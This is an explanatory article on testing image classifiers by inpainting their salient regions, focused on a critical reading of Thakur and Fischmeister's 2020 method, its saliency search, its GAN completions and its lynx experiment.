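# Reconstructing salient image regions with inpainting to test whether a classifier's decision is invariant

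## What is tested when the salient region is redrawn?

Saliency map reconstruction is a technique for studying image classifiers, which are programs that sort photographs into categories. An image-completion model replaces the part of a photograph that mattered most to the classifier's decision with plausible alternatives, and the classifier then sorts each altered photograph. If the category stays the same, the decision is invariant to the extent that it does not depend on the exact pixels of the original. Thakur and Fischmeister (2020) proposed the technique in *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* as a way to find "alternate explanations" for what a classifier does.

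### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes and can give no answer outside it. For networks trained on the ImageNet challenge data, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the list has 1,000 entries. The network computes a raw score $S_c$ for every class $c$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j},$$

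which makes them all positive and makes them add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. It need not be very probable, or right. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows one such network at work on three pictures: it labels a dog "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, a bowl of ramen "soup bowl" with 50%, and an octopus "eel" with 70%.

Thakur and Fischmeister's main example is a photograph of a lynx. ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, gave the class lynx a probability of 62.15%. They attribute this modest figure partly to the background, whose colour and pattern match the animal's coat. Lynx is the target class, meaning the class whose prediction needs explaining.

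### Two ways to make a saliency map

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel by its importance to the target class. Most methods for computing one either take gradients inside the network or change the input and observe the output.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the basic gradient method for deep networks. The lynx score is a complicated function of the pixels, but near a given photograph $I$ it is approximately linear, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$. The weights $w$ are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. The map plots the largest absolute weight across the three colour channels at each pixel, so bright spots show where a small change would alter the score most.

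The alternative needs no access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. In their picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top class became "tennis ball".

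Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used random masks in place of the square. A mask is an array the size of the image that records which pixels to keep. Their method multiplies the photograph by each mask, which darkens some patches, and runs the classifier on the result. It then averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the classifier gave the target class. Pixels that tend to be visible when that probability is high get high scores. Thakur and Fischmeister adapted this method for their own maps.

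### Where, but not what

Suppose the heatmap for the lynx highlights the face. The face evidently mattered more than the background, but the classifier might depend on the shape of the eyes, the texture of the fur, the dark markings around the muzzle, or just the presence of some kind of face in that position. The heatmap can't distinguish these properties, because they all occupy the same pixels and it has only one number for each pixel.

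In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), the heatmap for a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, highlighted the bird's head, particularly its black eye and red stripe. It didn't show whether the colour of these parts, their shape or both had determined the classification. The focus on the head also revealed little, because the heatmaps for other birds almost always highlighted the head or upper body too.

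A saliency map can highlight the same location even for unrelated classes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the class "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look essentially alike. *CASE* (2025) also reports nearly identical maps for different classes from many of the methods that build a heatmap from a network's internal activations.

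A gradient carries slightly more information than location alone, since its sign indicates whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. But this holds only for very small changes, so the gradient can't be used to predict how the score would change if the lynx had a differently shaped muzzle.

A heatmap shows which region mattered but not what about it mattered, and people tend to fill that in themselves. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps cited legs, tail and belly as reasons for a classification much more often than those who did not, and cited colour and background less often. If the classification depended on colour, the maps would have drawn participants' attention away from it.

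The reputation of these maps has not improved much since. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) rate saliency methods as helpful for triage and debugging but insufficient on their own to explain the internal computation. They also note that different methods can produce substantially different maps for the same prediction. This matters for reconstruction because the map determines which part of the photograph is redrawn.

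Achtibat and colleagues looked inside the network for what the classifier responds to, by tracing how much individual channels contributed to a prediction. Redrawing instead changes the contents of the salient region, without examining the network's internals.

### From grey patches to drawn faces

Early methods filled the region crudely. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced regions with a constant colour, random noise or a blurred version of the original. They wanted plausible changes but had no access to the process that generates natural images, so they used these three as stand-ins. A lynx with a grey rectangle for a face resembles nothing in the training data, so if the prediction changes, the cause may be the rectangle rather than the loss of the face.

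Researchers began using learned completions for this purpose in 2018, when *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues) filled the hole with content from a generative model that takes the surrounding pixels into account. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) added such a model to three existing saliency methods. Both papers used completion to remove evidence, whereas Thakur and Fischmeister used it to vary the evidence.

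Grey and blurred patches are still used, often for scoring saliency maps, although the objection to them still holds. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) acknowledges that they produce inputs unlike anything the model met in training, and describes this as a bigger problem for MRI scans, where fine texture is diagnostic, than for ordinary photographs. Blurring also often performs poorly with modern large image models, according to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025). *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to paste in the pixels of a paired source image. An ordinary photograph of a lynx usually has no such pair, so the remaining option is to fill the region with a generative model.

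Inpainting, or image completion, fills a missing region of an image with content that fits the context. The context is everything outside the region, which is left unchanged. Each filled-in version is called a completion, and the model that produces it is called the generator. Three designs are in common use.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent code, which is a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. A basic GAN generates whole images and cannot take a photograph with a missing region as input. To use it for inpainting, one searches for a code whose image matches the rest of the photograph and still scores well with the discriminator, then copies the matching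 part of that image into the missing region. Thakur and Fischmeister used this method. Searches from different starting codes can produce different faces.

A feed-forward inpainter takes the photograph with its hole, together with the mask, and outputs a filled-in picture in one pass, without a search. To train it, developers cut holes in intact photographs and adjust the network until its fillings look right. Many feed-forward inpainters also train against a discriminator, including the Contextual Attention GAN that Chang and colleagues used, so the word GAN in a model's name isn't enough to tell how it fills a hole. These networks are attractive mainly because they are fast, but many return the same completion every time for the same hole, which is a drawback for a test that needs several different ones.

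A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many small steps. For inpainting, the known pixels outside the hole constrain the result. Changing the starting noise makes it easy to get varied completions, though each one usually takes more computation than a single pass through a feed-forward network. Diffusion models came into wide use only after Thakur and Fischmeister published.

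### The test in four steps

For the lynx, the test runs as follows.

1. Find the region. Compute a saliency map for the class lynx and mark off the part with the highest scores, in this case the face.
2. Erase it. Make a mask $B$ that equals one inside the region and zero everywhere else, and discard the pixels where it equals one.
3. Draw several completions. Each time, the generator supplies new content $\hat{x}_k$ for the region, and the rest of the photograph $x$ stays in place: $x_k = (1 - B) \odot x + B \odot \hat{x}_k$, where $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel.
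4. Classify each one. Run the unchanged classifier on every $x_k$ and note whether lynx is still the top class.

The survival rate is the share of all completions that pass the last step. Each completion either passes or fails, so the probability of lynx can fall well below 62.15% and the completion still passes if lynx remains the most probable class.

The test measures whether the class survives when the face is replaced with a different but similar one. Fong and Vedaldi had already described explanations of this general form, such as the rule that a classifier gives the same output for two images that differ only by a rotation. They measure the quality of such a rule by how often it fails. In the lynx test, the two images share their context and differ in the redrawn face, and the survival rate estimates how often the rule "same context, same class" holds. Fong and Vedaldi also point out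 that such a rule can be trivially true, since every classifier is invariant to a rotation of zero degrees. A completion that restores the original face almost exactly would pass the test just as trivially, so survival is informative only if the faces differ.

Even when they do differ, the survival rate is hard to interpret. If nine in ten completions keep the class, the classifier may accept a wide range of lynx-like faces. Or it may never have needed the face, because the body and spotted coat in the context are enough for it to choose the class, and the heatmap was misleading. The survival rate could be the same in both cases.

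The inpainted content may itself also cause the classifier to keep its original prediction. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, warned that the usual ways of removing evidence from an image also add evidence. If a region is painted plain green, the classifier may respond to it as grass, which raises the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as giraffe. Petsiuk and colleagues raised a similar concern about showing part of a photograph on a blank canvas, because the top class may become "balloon" if the visible part is oval.

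Crude fillings cause this by accident, but a good generator can cause it by design, because it is built to draw what the context suggests. A hole surrounded by a lynx's coat suggests a lynx's face. The new face may then contain injected evidence, meaning features in favour of the target class that the completion adds and the classifier detects. In that case, a high survival rate partly measures how well the generator draws lynxes.

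## How are the salient region and its alternatives produced?

Thakur and Fischmeister presented their method in a paper and a poster at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition. A random search over masks finds the salient region, using only the classifier's output. A search inside a GAN then generates new content for that region, without using the classifier until the end. In several places the printed formulas don't match the explanations around them, and one mismatch bears on whether the completions are really alternatives to the original region.

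### RISE, the starting point

The search for the salient region builds on RISE, the random-mask method of Petsiuk and colleagues. They define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right],$$

where $I$ is the photograph, $M$ a random mask and $f$ the probability that the classifier gives the target class. This is the average probability over all the masks that leave the pixel visible. If a pixel near the lynx's eye is visible in two of four masks, and the classifier gives lynx a probability of 0.6 for one of them and 0.4 for the other, the pixel scores 0.5.

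RISE starts each mask as a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which softens the edges of the cells by blending neighbouring values, and then shifts it by a random number of pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues did not choose pixels one by one because scattered changes to single pixels can sharply change a classifier's output, and because a 224 × 224 image has $2^{50{,}176}$ possible pixel masks, compared with $2^{49}$ for the grid. The soft edges make the definition above slightly inexact. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes in its derivation that *average over the masks that show the pixel* strictly applies only to masks of zeros and ones.

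RISE requires a lot of computation because it runs the classifier separately for each mask. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still puts the typical requirement in the thousands. With fewer masks, the maps are noisy. In a small test on weather models, *GeoXplain* (2026) compared maps from independent sets of masks and found an average correlation of about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024.

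Part of the reason is that RISE draws every mask independently. If a mask shows the lynx's face and the classifier responds strongly, that result doesn't influence the next mask. Petsiuk and colleagues left smarter sampling to future work, and *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations* (2019) uses the map computed so far to decide where to sample next. Thakur and Fischmeister also made each mask depend on the previous one. They report about 1,000 iterations for their method and about 5,000 for RISE.

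The saving in time may be smaller than the saving in iterations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes RISE as "embarrassingly parallel", meaning a computer can process all the masks at once. In the 2020 method, an iteration can't begin until the classifier has finished the previous one.

### The 2020 update rule

The algorithm starts from a small random grid (8 × 8 on the poster) in which each cell is either on (one) or off (zero). Each iteration then does the following.

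1. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, and multiply the photograph by it.
2. Run the classifier on the result and read $p$, the probability of the target class.
3. Pick at random a fraction $p$ of the on cells and a fraction $1-p$ of the off cells. Together these form the new on set, and every other cell goes off.
4. Multiply the value of each on cell by $p$, and set each off cell to zero.
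5. Compute the total variation $V$, which is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring values in the mask. Then add $\eta\,\Delta V\,\Delta p$ to the mask, where $\eta$ is a constant and $\Delta$ stands for the change since the previous iteration.

After the last iteration, the algorithm returns the current enlarged mask as the saliency map.

For example, a grid might have 16 cells, 8 on and 8 off. If the classifier gives lynx a probability of 0.75, 6 of the on cells stay on and 2 of the off cells turn on. If the probability is 0.25, 2 stay on and 6 turn on. So the more strongly the on cells support the class, the more of them stay on. At 0.5, the new set takes 4 cells from each half, so it doesn't depend on which cells were on before.

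In all of these cases 8 cells are on afterwards, because $8p + 8(1-p) = 8$ whatever $p$ is. If more or fewer than half of the cells are on at the start, the number moves towards half. With 12 cells on and a probability of 0.75, the next set has $9 + 1 = 10$. Each iteration multiplies the distance from half by $2p - 1$. Choosing cells this way can't narrow the map down to a face that fills a tenth of the photograph, so any narrowing has to come from the values in the cells.

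The rule also uses 0.5 as a dividing line, which is awkward for a photograph like the lynx. The classifier gave the intact picture only 62.15%, and hiding half of it would probably lower that figure. If the best mask reaches only 0.4, it loses 60% of its cells in the next step. A mask at 0.1 loses 90%, so the search still favours the better mask but discards most of it.

### Where the pseudocode and the text disagree

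Step 4 multiplies the values repeatedly. In the 16-cell example, the 6 surviving cells drop from 1 to 0.75. If the next probability is 0.25, the cells that survive again drop to about 0.19. After ten iterations with a probability of 0.6, a cell that has survived every time has a value of 0.006. Long survival should indicate importance, but here it makes a cell darker. RISE avoids this problem by adding up the weighted masks and dividing by how often each pixel was visible.

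A cell that has just been switched on still has a value of zero, and multiplying zero by $p$ gives zero, so the photograph stays black there even though the cell is on. An implementation would presumably set new cells to one first, but the pseudocode omits this step.

The term in step 5 is meant to stop the mask from settling too early. Thakur and Fischmeister explain that it should subtract a large penalty from the on cells when $p$ hardly changes and a small one when $p$ changes a lot. The printed product does the opposite. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\Delta V = -4$, a change of 0.5 in $p$ lowers the mask by 0.2, while a change of 0.01 lowers it by 0.004. The product also shifts every cell by the same amount, so it can't favour one region over another, and when $V$ and $p$ rise together it adds to the mask instead of subtracting.

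Total variation has a clearer role in the earlier method of Fong and Vedaldi, who included it as a penalty in the function they minimised. On a 4 × 4 grid, a mask with its left half on has a total variation of 4, and a checkerboard has 24, so penalising total variation favours compact regions. They needed the penalty because their search otherwise found masks with fine structure that caused the network to make errors, including one with swirls along the rim of a cup. Their search uses gradients through the classifier, whereas the 2020 method uses only the classifier's output. Thakur and Fischmeister call their own procedure "empirical risk minimization", which normally means choosing whatever gives the lowest average loss on a set of examples, but the pseudocode contains no loss to minimise.

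Running the pseudocode exactly as printed would probably not reproduce Thakur and Fischmeister's maps, which did reasonably well in tests. Researchers usually score a saliency map by adding pixels to an image, or deleting them, in order of importance and tracking the probability of the target class. With a good map, the probability rises quickly under insertion and falls quickly under deletion. Thakur and Fischmeister compared their maps with RISE on three classifiers and two image collections, and theirs did better in five of the six combinations on each score. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, their insertion score was 63.16%, against 60.32% for RISE. However, Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 72.67% for RISE with the same type of network, also on ImageNet. The images and settings may have differed, but the gap between the two RISE scores is about four times Thakur and Fischmeister's improvement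 over RISE.

### From the map to a box

The reconstruction uses the saliency map only to place a bounding box. According to the poster by Thakur and Fischmeister, a threshold selects the map's high values, and a rectangle around them becomes the binary bounding box $B$. A one in the saliency mask $M$ marks a visible pixel, whereas a one in $B$ marks a pixel that will be removed. Differences in saliency between pixels inside the box have no further effect, so the problems with the update rule matter only to the extent that they move or resize the box.

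Thakur and Fischmeister illustrate the instability of perturbation methods with two saliency maps for the same photograph of broccoli, which highlight regions with no overlap. Their own algorithm starts from a random mask and picks cells at random, so two runs on the same photograph might erase different things. Because the region is a rectangle, a box around a lynx's face will usually include some background or coat in its corners, which the generator also has to redraw.

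### Searching for a face that fits

Thakur and Fischmeister filled the box with a technique adapted from *Semantic Image Inpainting with Perceptual and Contextual Losses* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016). It searches over the latent code $z$ of a trained GAN while keeping the generator $G$ and the discriminator $D$ fixed.

The search starts with a random code, which produces an image unrelated to the photograph. A loss measures how badly the image fits. Backpropagation computes gradients through the network, which show how to change each number in the code to reduce the loss. The search updates the code and repeats the process until the image fits reasonably well.

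Thakur and Fischmeister credit this iterative search partly to Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Context Encoders*, but a context encoder is a feed-forward inpainter and does no search. Pathak and colleagues got better results without random input, so their model produces only one completion for each hole.

Yeh and colleagues used a loss with two parts. The context loss compares the generated image with the photograph outside the hole. In the notation used here, where $1 - B$ equals one for every surviving pixel, it is

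$$L_{\text{context}}(z) = \left\lVert (1-B) \odot G(z) - (1-B) \odot I \right\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences. Pixels inside the hole have a weight of zero, so the search has no information about what was there. The perceptual loss is $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, where $D(G(z))$ is the discriminator's estimate of how likely the image is to be real, and it falls as that estimate rises. Without it, the search sometimes ended in images that matched the surroundings but looked wrong. The total is $L_{\text{context}} + \lambda L_{\text{perceptual}}$, and Yeh and colleagues found that the weight $\lambda$ had to be fairly small to keep the image close to the known pixels.

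Thakur and Fischmeister print their version as

$$L_{\text{cxt}}(z) = I \odot (1-R) - G(z) \odot (1-R), \qquad L_{\text{dis}}(z) = -D(G(z)),$$

and add the two together. $R$ is a mask of weights. They describe the context loss as a squared error, but the formula has no square. Without one it gives an array of positive and negative differences instead of a single number, and if one simply added those up, the search could lower the loss indefinitely by making the generated image brighter. The missing square must be a slip. The poster also gives a mean squared error for this part.

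Their discriminator loss is a gentler version of the earlier one. As the discriminator's estimate rises, $-D$ falls at a constant rate, while $\log(1-D)$ falls increasingly fast, with a slope ten times as steep at an estimate of 0.9. This probably matters less than the absence of $\lambda$. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 values. If the squared error averages 0.01 per value and the loss sums the errors, the context part is about 120, and the discriminator's estimate, which lies between zero and one, has almost no effect. If the loss takes the mean instead, the context part is 0.01, and the discriminator dominates. Summing would tend to produce faces that match the coat but may look strange, while averaging would tend to produce convincing animals that don't belong in this photograph. The printed formula doesn't determine which applies, although the poster's mean squared error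 points to averaging.

### Which pixels does the search compare?

The mask $R$ causes a more serious difficulty. Thakur and Fischmeister want pixels near the box to count more than distant ones, which is reasonable, since the fur beside a missing face is a better guide to it than a rock in the corner. They obtain $R$ by "inverting B, followed by convolving B" with a kernel, a small window (15 × 15 for the lynx) that replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. It isn't clear whether the convolution applies to the inverted box or to $B$ itself. The context loss then multiplies by $1 - R$, which inverts the weights again.

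The choice determines whether the search can use the erased face. If the kernel is uniform and the box is large, the context loss would weight the pixels near the middle of one side of the box as follows.

| Weights in the context loss | Centre of the box | Just inside the edge | Just outside the edge | Far outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeh and colleagues, binary mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
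| $1-R$, with $R$ made from the inverted box | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |
| $1-R$, with $R$ made from $B$ itself | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |

If $R$ comes from the inverted box, $1 - R$ is a blurred copy of $B$. Outside the box, this has the intended effect because the weights fall from the edge to zero eight pixels out. But the erased pixels get the highest weights, so the search would favor a code that reproduces the original face, which it should replace, and would ignore most of the photograph. It would then be unsurprising if the classifier still predicted lynx for the resulting near-copies.

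If $R$ is computed from $B$ without the inversion, the centre of the box has no weight, as it should. Part of the face still influences the search through a strip seven pixels deep along the inside of the edge. But the weights outside the box increase with distance, which is the opposite of what Thakur and Fischmeister intended.

There is some evidence of what they meant. They call $(1-R) \odot I$ the corrupt image, which makes sense only if the multiplication blanks out the box. They also write about reconstructing the region from the evidence in its neighbourhood. The weighting resembles a later version of the inpainting method by Yeh and colleagues. *Chest X-ray Inpainting with Deep Generative Models* (Sogancioglu, Belli and colleagues, 2018) describes that version as matching only the image outside the hole, with stricter matching for pixels close to it. Multiplying the blurred box by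 $1 - B$ would produce exactly this pattern. The code may well include that multiplication even though the paper omits it.

The poster by Thakur and Fischmeister doesn't resolve the question. It describes $R$ as an inverted and convolved version of the box, which fits the troublesome case, and it writes the error as a plain comparison between $x$ and $x'$, without weights. The published description is therefore ambiguous, and the code could be correct. Completions that look different from the original face don't show that the search excluded the erased pixels, because a small GAN would make a poor copy even if the search compared every one of them. Someone with the code could easily test this by filling the box with random colours before the search and running it again from the same starting codes, with all other settings fixed. If the completions change, the erased pixels are influencing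 them.

### Pasting, repeating and selecting

Once the search has found a code $z'$, the final picture is $I \odot (1-B) + B \odot G(z')$. The pixels outside the box are left unchanged, so any mismatch with the generated image shows up as a seam. Yeh and colleagues often found that the pasted content was right but its brightness was off. They corrected this with Poisson blending, which keeps the contrasts within the pasted region and adjusts its overall level to match the border. The 2020 paper describes no such step. A seam matters here because neural networks can detect it. When Pathak and colleagues showed their discriminator the context along with the filled region, it easily separated real images from completed ones by the discontinuity between the region and its context. A classifier might also react to the outline of the box, so a completion could fail because of the pasting rather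 than the generated face.

Sogancioglu and colleagues independently compared the latent search with a context encoder and the Contextual Attention GAN, using each to fill in the central 64 × 64 pixels removed from patches of chest X-rays. On healthy patches, the latent search came closest to the true pixels by the standard measure of pixel error, but its completions were also the easiest to detect. A researcher with more than 20 years of experience in reading chest X-rays was shown real and completed images side by side. The researcher identified the real one in about 67% of pairs for the latent search, 59% for the context encoder and 37% for the Contextual Attention GAN, where guessing would give 50%. Photographs of animals are likely to be harder to complete than X-rays. Yeh and colleagues, who had tested the search on faces and house numbers, warned that their GAN was too small to represent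 complex scenes.

To get several alternatives, Thakur and Fischmeister repeat the search from $k$ random codes drawn from a normal distribution. They used $k = 64$ for the lynx. The results vary because the surroundings often don't determine the region's content. Yeh and colleagues listed this variety as a weakness of the technique. In one of their examples, a house number 6 came back as a 3. This is an error in inpainting, but a test of invariance needs alternatives that differ from the original.

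The $k$ completions differ because searches from different starts get stuck at different codes or stop before converging, so they aren't a random sample of all the faces that would fit. Every search minimises the same loss, and if one code had the lowest loss, a perfect search would return it each time. The number and size of the steps can therefore affect how much the faces differ, and through that the survival rate. Thakur and Fischmeister also acknowledge that when a code fails to capture the surroundings, the new content won't resemble the original region.

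The last step is to run the classifier on all $k$ pictures. Those that keep the original prediction become the "alternative explanations", and the rest are discarded, so a gallery of these explanations doesn't show what fraction of the pictures kept the prediction. The classifier has no influence on the faces before this step, because neither loss contains its output. This avoids a problem Fong and Vedaldi ran into, where optimising the classifier's score directly produced artifacts that exploited the network's quirks. The method also needs no access to the classifier's internals, since it computes gradients only through the GAN.

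## What did the original experiment find?

Thakur and Fischmeister give reconstruction results for only one photograph, the lynx, and one classifier, ResNet50. They write that other images from the ImageNet test set "followed a similar trend" but give no figures for them. They tested their saliency maps much more widely, but those scores measure how well the maps locate the evidence, not whether other content could replace it.

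### One photograph, 64 completions

The researchers picked the lynx photograph because its background makes the class hard to tell apart from others. To generate completions, they trained a GAN on 40,000 ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels to speed up training. They pasted the 64 completions into the lynx photograph and enlarged the resulting images to 224 × 224 pixels for ResNet50.

This was a difficult task for a small GAN. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) used about 200,000 cropped and roughly aligned face photographs in *Semantic Image Inpainting with Deep Generative Models*, the later version of their inpainting paper. By contrast, ImageNet photographs show a thousand kinds of things in varied positions. If the 40,000 training images were spread evenly across the classes, about 40 of them showed a lynx.

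Other researchers had struggled with the same data. According to *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), a standard GAN trained on all 1,000 classes learned natural-looking colours and textures but no objects. An improved version drew fur, eyes and noses, but didn't combine them into an animal with realistic anatomy. In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016), Odena, Olah and Shlens got worse pictures as they added classes, so they trained 100 separate GANs on ten classes each. Even then, a classifier called Inception recognised the intended class in only about 10% of their 128 × 128 pictures.

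The low resolution also affects the part of the photograph that should stay the same. Thakur and Fischmeister explain that their pictures look pixelated because they enlarged the reconstructed images from 64 × 64, which apparently applies to the whole picture, including the coat and the background. When Odena and colleagues tested the effect of such a loss on real ImageNet photographs, Inception classified 81% correctly at 128 × 128 pixels, but only 54% after they had shrunk the photographs to 64 × 64 and enlarged them again.

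The experiment needed a baseline, the probability ResNet50 gives the intact lynx photograph after it has been shrunk and enlarged again. If the resized photograph scored 45%, a completion that also scored 45% would have lost nothing because of its new face. Thakur and Fischmeister report no such baseline. They compare the completions with the sharp original, which mixes the effect of the new face with the effect of the detail lost in resizing.

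### What the percentages mean

Thakur and Fischmeister use "accuracy" for the probability of a class, whereas it normally means the share of images that a classifier labels correctly. They report an "accuracy" of 62.15% for the original lynx photograph and an average of 64% for the completions they show. In the usual sense, accuracy on a single photograph can only be 0 or 100%. ResNet50 classified all the completions shown as lynx, so its accuracy on them in that sense is 100%, and the 64% must be an average probability.

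The average covers only completions that kept the class, so it doesn't show that the classifier generally gives the new faces a slightly higher lynx probability than the real one. If 16 of the 64 completions had a lynx probability of 64% and the other 48 had 10%, the average would be 64% for the accepted ones and 23.5% for all of them. A graph shows how many completions passed for each bounding box size, but the number isn't given in the text.

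The abstract reports a third number, "a classification accuracy of 89%" for reconstructing the salient region. Most readers would take this to mean that 89% of the completions kept the class. The number doesn't appear in the body of the paper. The conference poster by Thakur and Fischmeister prints it beside the lynx completions, with a standard deviation of 0.2%, so it seems to concern the same animal and perhaps a different run.

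The 89% is not safe to quote as the proportion of completions that kept the class, because neither reading of it fits well. If it is an average probability, a standard deviation of 0.2% means that ResNet50 gave nearly the same probability to a whole set of different faces, and the average is far above the 64% in the paper. If it is a survival rate, 57 of 64 completions would give 89.06%, but nearly two thirds of all whole percentages can be reached by rounding some count out of 64, so the match could easily be chance. It would also be odd to report a standard deviation for a single proportion.

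### The dark patch

Most of the accepted faces have a dark patch around the mouth and the lower part of the nose. Thakur and Fischmeister infer that this area is essential to the class "lynx".

The paper doesn't report whether the rejected faces also have the patch. Suppose 40 of the 64 completions passed and 36 of those had the patch. If 22 of the 24 rejected faces also had it, the patch would just be something this generator tends to draw. If only 3 did, the classifier would probably be responding to the patch or to something that usually comes with it.

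There are good reasons, none involving the classifier, to expect the patch in both groups. All 64 searches used the same generator and had the same surroundings to match. The pictures in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* suggest that GANs trained on ImageNet learn to draw noses before they learn where noses belong. If the erased pixels influenced the search, as one reading of the printed formula implies, the original lynx's dark muzzle could have reappeared repeatedly.

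Even a strong association would not show that the patch is essential. Thakur and Fischmeister observe it in "most" of the reconstructed parts, and if any accepted face lacks it, the classifier can predict lynx without it. A more direct test would be to lighten the patch in the accepted pictures without changing anything else and check whether ResNet50 still predicts lynx. One could also paint a patch into the rejected pictures.

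### Measuring variation by colour

Thakur and Fischmeister plotted a histogram of the pixel values in each reconstructed region next to one for the original region and calculated a t-score for each pair. They took high scores as evidence that the accepted faces differed significantly from the original.

They don't print a formula, but a t-score usually compares two averages:

$$t = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{s_a^2/n_a + s_b^2/n_b}}.$$

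Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ would be the average pixel values in the two regions, $s_a$ and $s_b$ their standard deviations, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ the numbers of pixels. The score grows with both the difference in averages and the number of pixels. For two regions of 10,000 pixels with a standard deviation of 50, on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference of 2 in average brightness gives a t-score of about 2.8. This exceeds the usual threshold for significance, though hardly anyone would see the difference.

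Enlarging the pictures from 64 × 64 to 224 × 224 makes this worse, because each pixel becomes about 12 and the formula counts all of them as separate measurements. If both regions were enlarged copies, this alone would multiply the score by 3.5, so the 2.8 in the example would be 0.8 without it.

The larger problem is that a histogram records how many pixels have each value but not where they are. Turning the lynx's face upside down leaves the histogram unchanged, so the t-score is zero. Thakur and Fischmeister name rotation and inversion among the variations they hope to find, but their measure can't detect either. It does give a high score to a copy of the face that is identical except for being slightly too bright. Without blending, some of the measured variation may just be poor colour matching.

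Yeh and colleagues had a related problem when they scored their completions by pixel error. In one example, their method gave a person a different hairstyle from the one in the photograph. The result looked realistic, but it scored 1.73 decibels worse than a context encoder's completion with visible artifacts. They pointed out that the original is only one of many valid completions, so distance from it is a poor measure of quality. It's also a poor measure of meaningful variety, because an artifact can change as many pixels as a new hairstyle. For the lynx, one would want to know whether the shape of the muzzle or the position of the eyes had changed.

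### Smaller boxes

Thakur and Fischmeister also repeated the reconstruction with smaller bounding boxes, shrinking the box in steps of 10% to half its original size. ResNet50 classified more completions as lynx as the box shrank, and the most at half size. They explain that a smaller hole has more evidence around it, which helps the generator draw something that fits.

This may well be true, but a smaller box also leaves more of the real lynx in the picture. Halving the box restores half of the erased region if "half" refers to area, or three quarters if it refers to the length of each side. With a box of size zero, all 64 completions would be the original photograph, and all would pass as long as the photograph itself still passed at the lower resolution. The count therefore tends to rise towards 64 as the box shrinks, even if the generator never improves.

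An experiment in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) shows how much the leftover pixels can matter. It removed the salient regions from photographs and filled the gaps by simple inpainting. Inpainting raised classification accuracy dramatically when the regions came from maps fitted to one classifier, but didn't help when they came from maps designed to work for any classifier. The paper attributes this to the second kind of map leaving no useful evidence outside the removed regions. For the lynx, one could fill the same series of boxes with flat grey. If the number of passes rose just as steeply, the returning pixels would account for the trend.

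With 80% of the box retained, the average lynx probability was 63.4%, close to the 64% reported for the completions in the main experiment. The number of completions that pass can go up while this average hardly moves, because each extra completion that barely passes pulls the average down.

Thakur and Fischmeister found that the generator's loss also fell as the box shrank, and they took this as a sign that the completions fit better. But the loss may have fallen only because the search had fewer pixels to compare. Halving the sides of a square box cuts its area to a quarter and its border to half, so a loss that adds up errors inside the box, or in a narrow band around it, would shrink even if the match at each pixel were no better. A loss that covered the whole rest of the photograph would tend to rise, because a smaller box leaves more pixels to match. The falling loss therefore suggests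 that the search concentrated on pixels in or near the box, but it doesn't show whether these included the erased face.

### How good were the saliency maps?

For the saliency maps, Thakur and Fischmeister used VGG16, ResNet50 and Inception V3, with images from ImageNet and from MS-COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes. Besides RISE, they compared their maps with three other methods:

- Grad-CAM combines the activation maps of a late layer in the network, weighting each by the gradient of the class score.
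- LIME divides the picture into patches, hides random combinations of them and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses.
- Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that mostly highlights edges.

Insertion and deletion scores are areas under the curve of the target class's probability, so a good map scores high on insertion and low on deletion. The table gives the scores in percent. It omits Grad-CAM and LIME, as well as Guided Backpropagation's insertion scores, which never exceeded 50%.

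| Classifier and images | Insertion, 2020 method | Insertion, RISE | Deletion, 2020 method | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, Guided Backpropagation |
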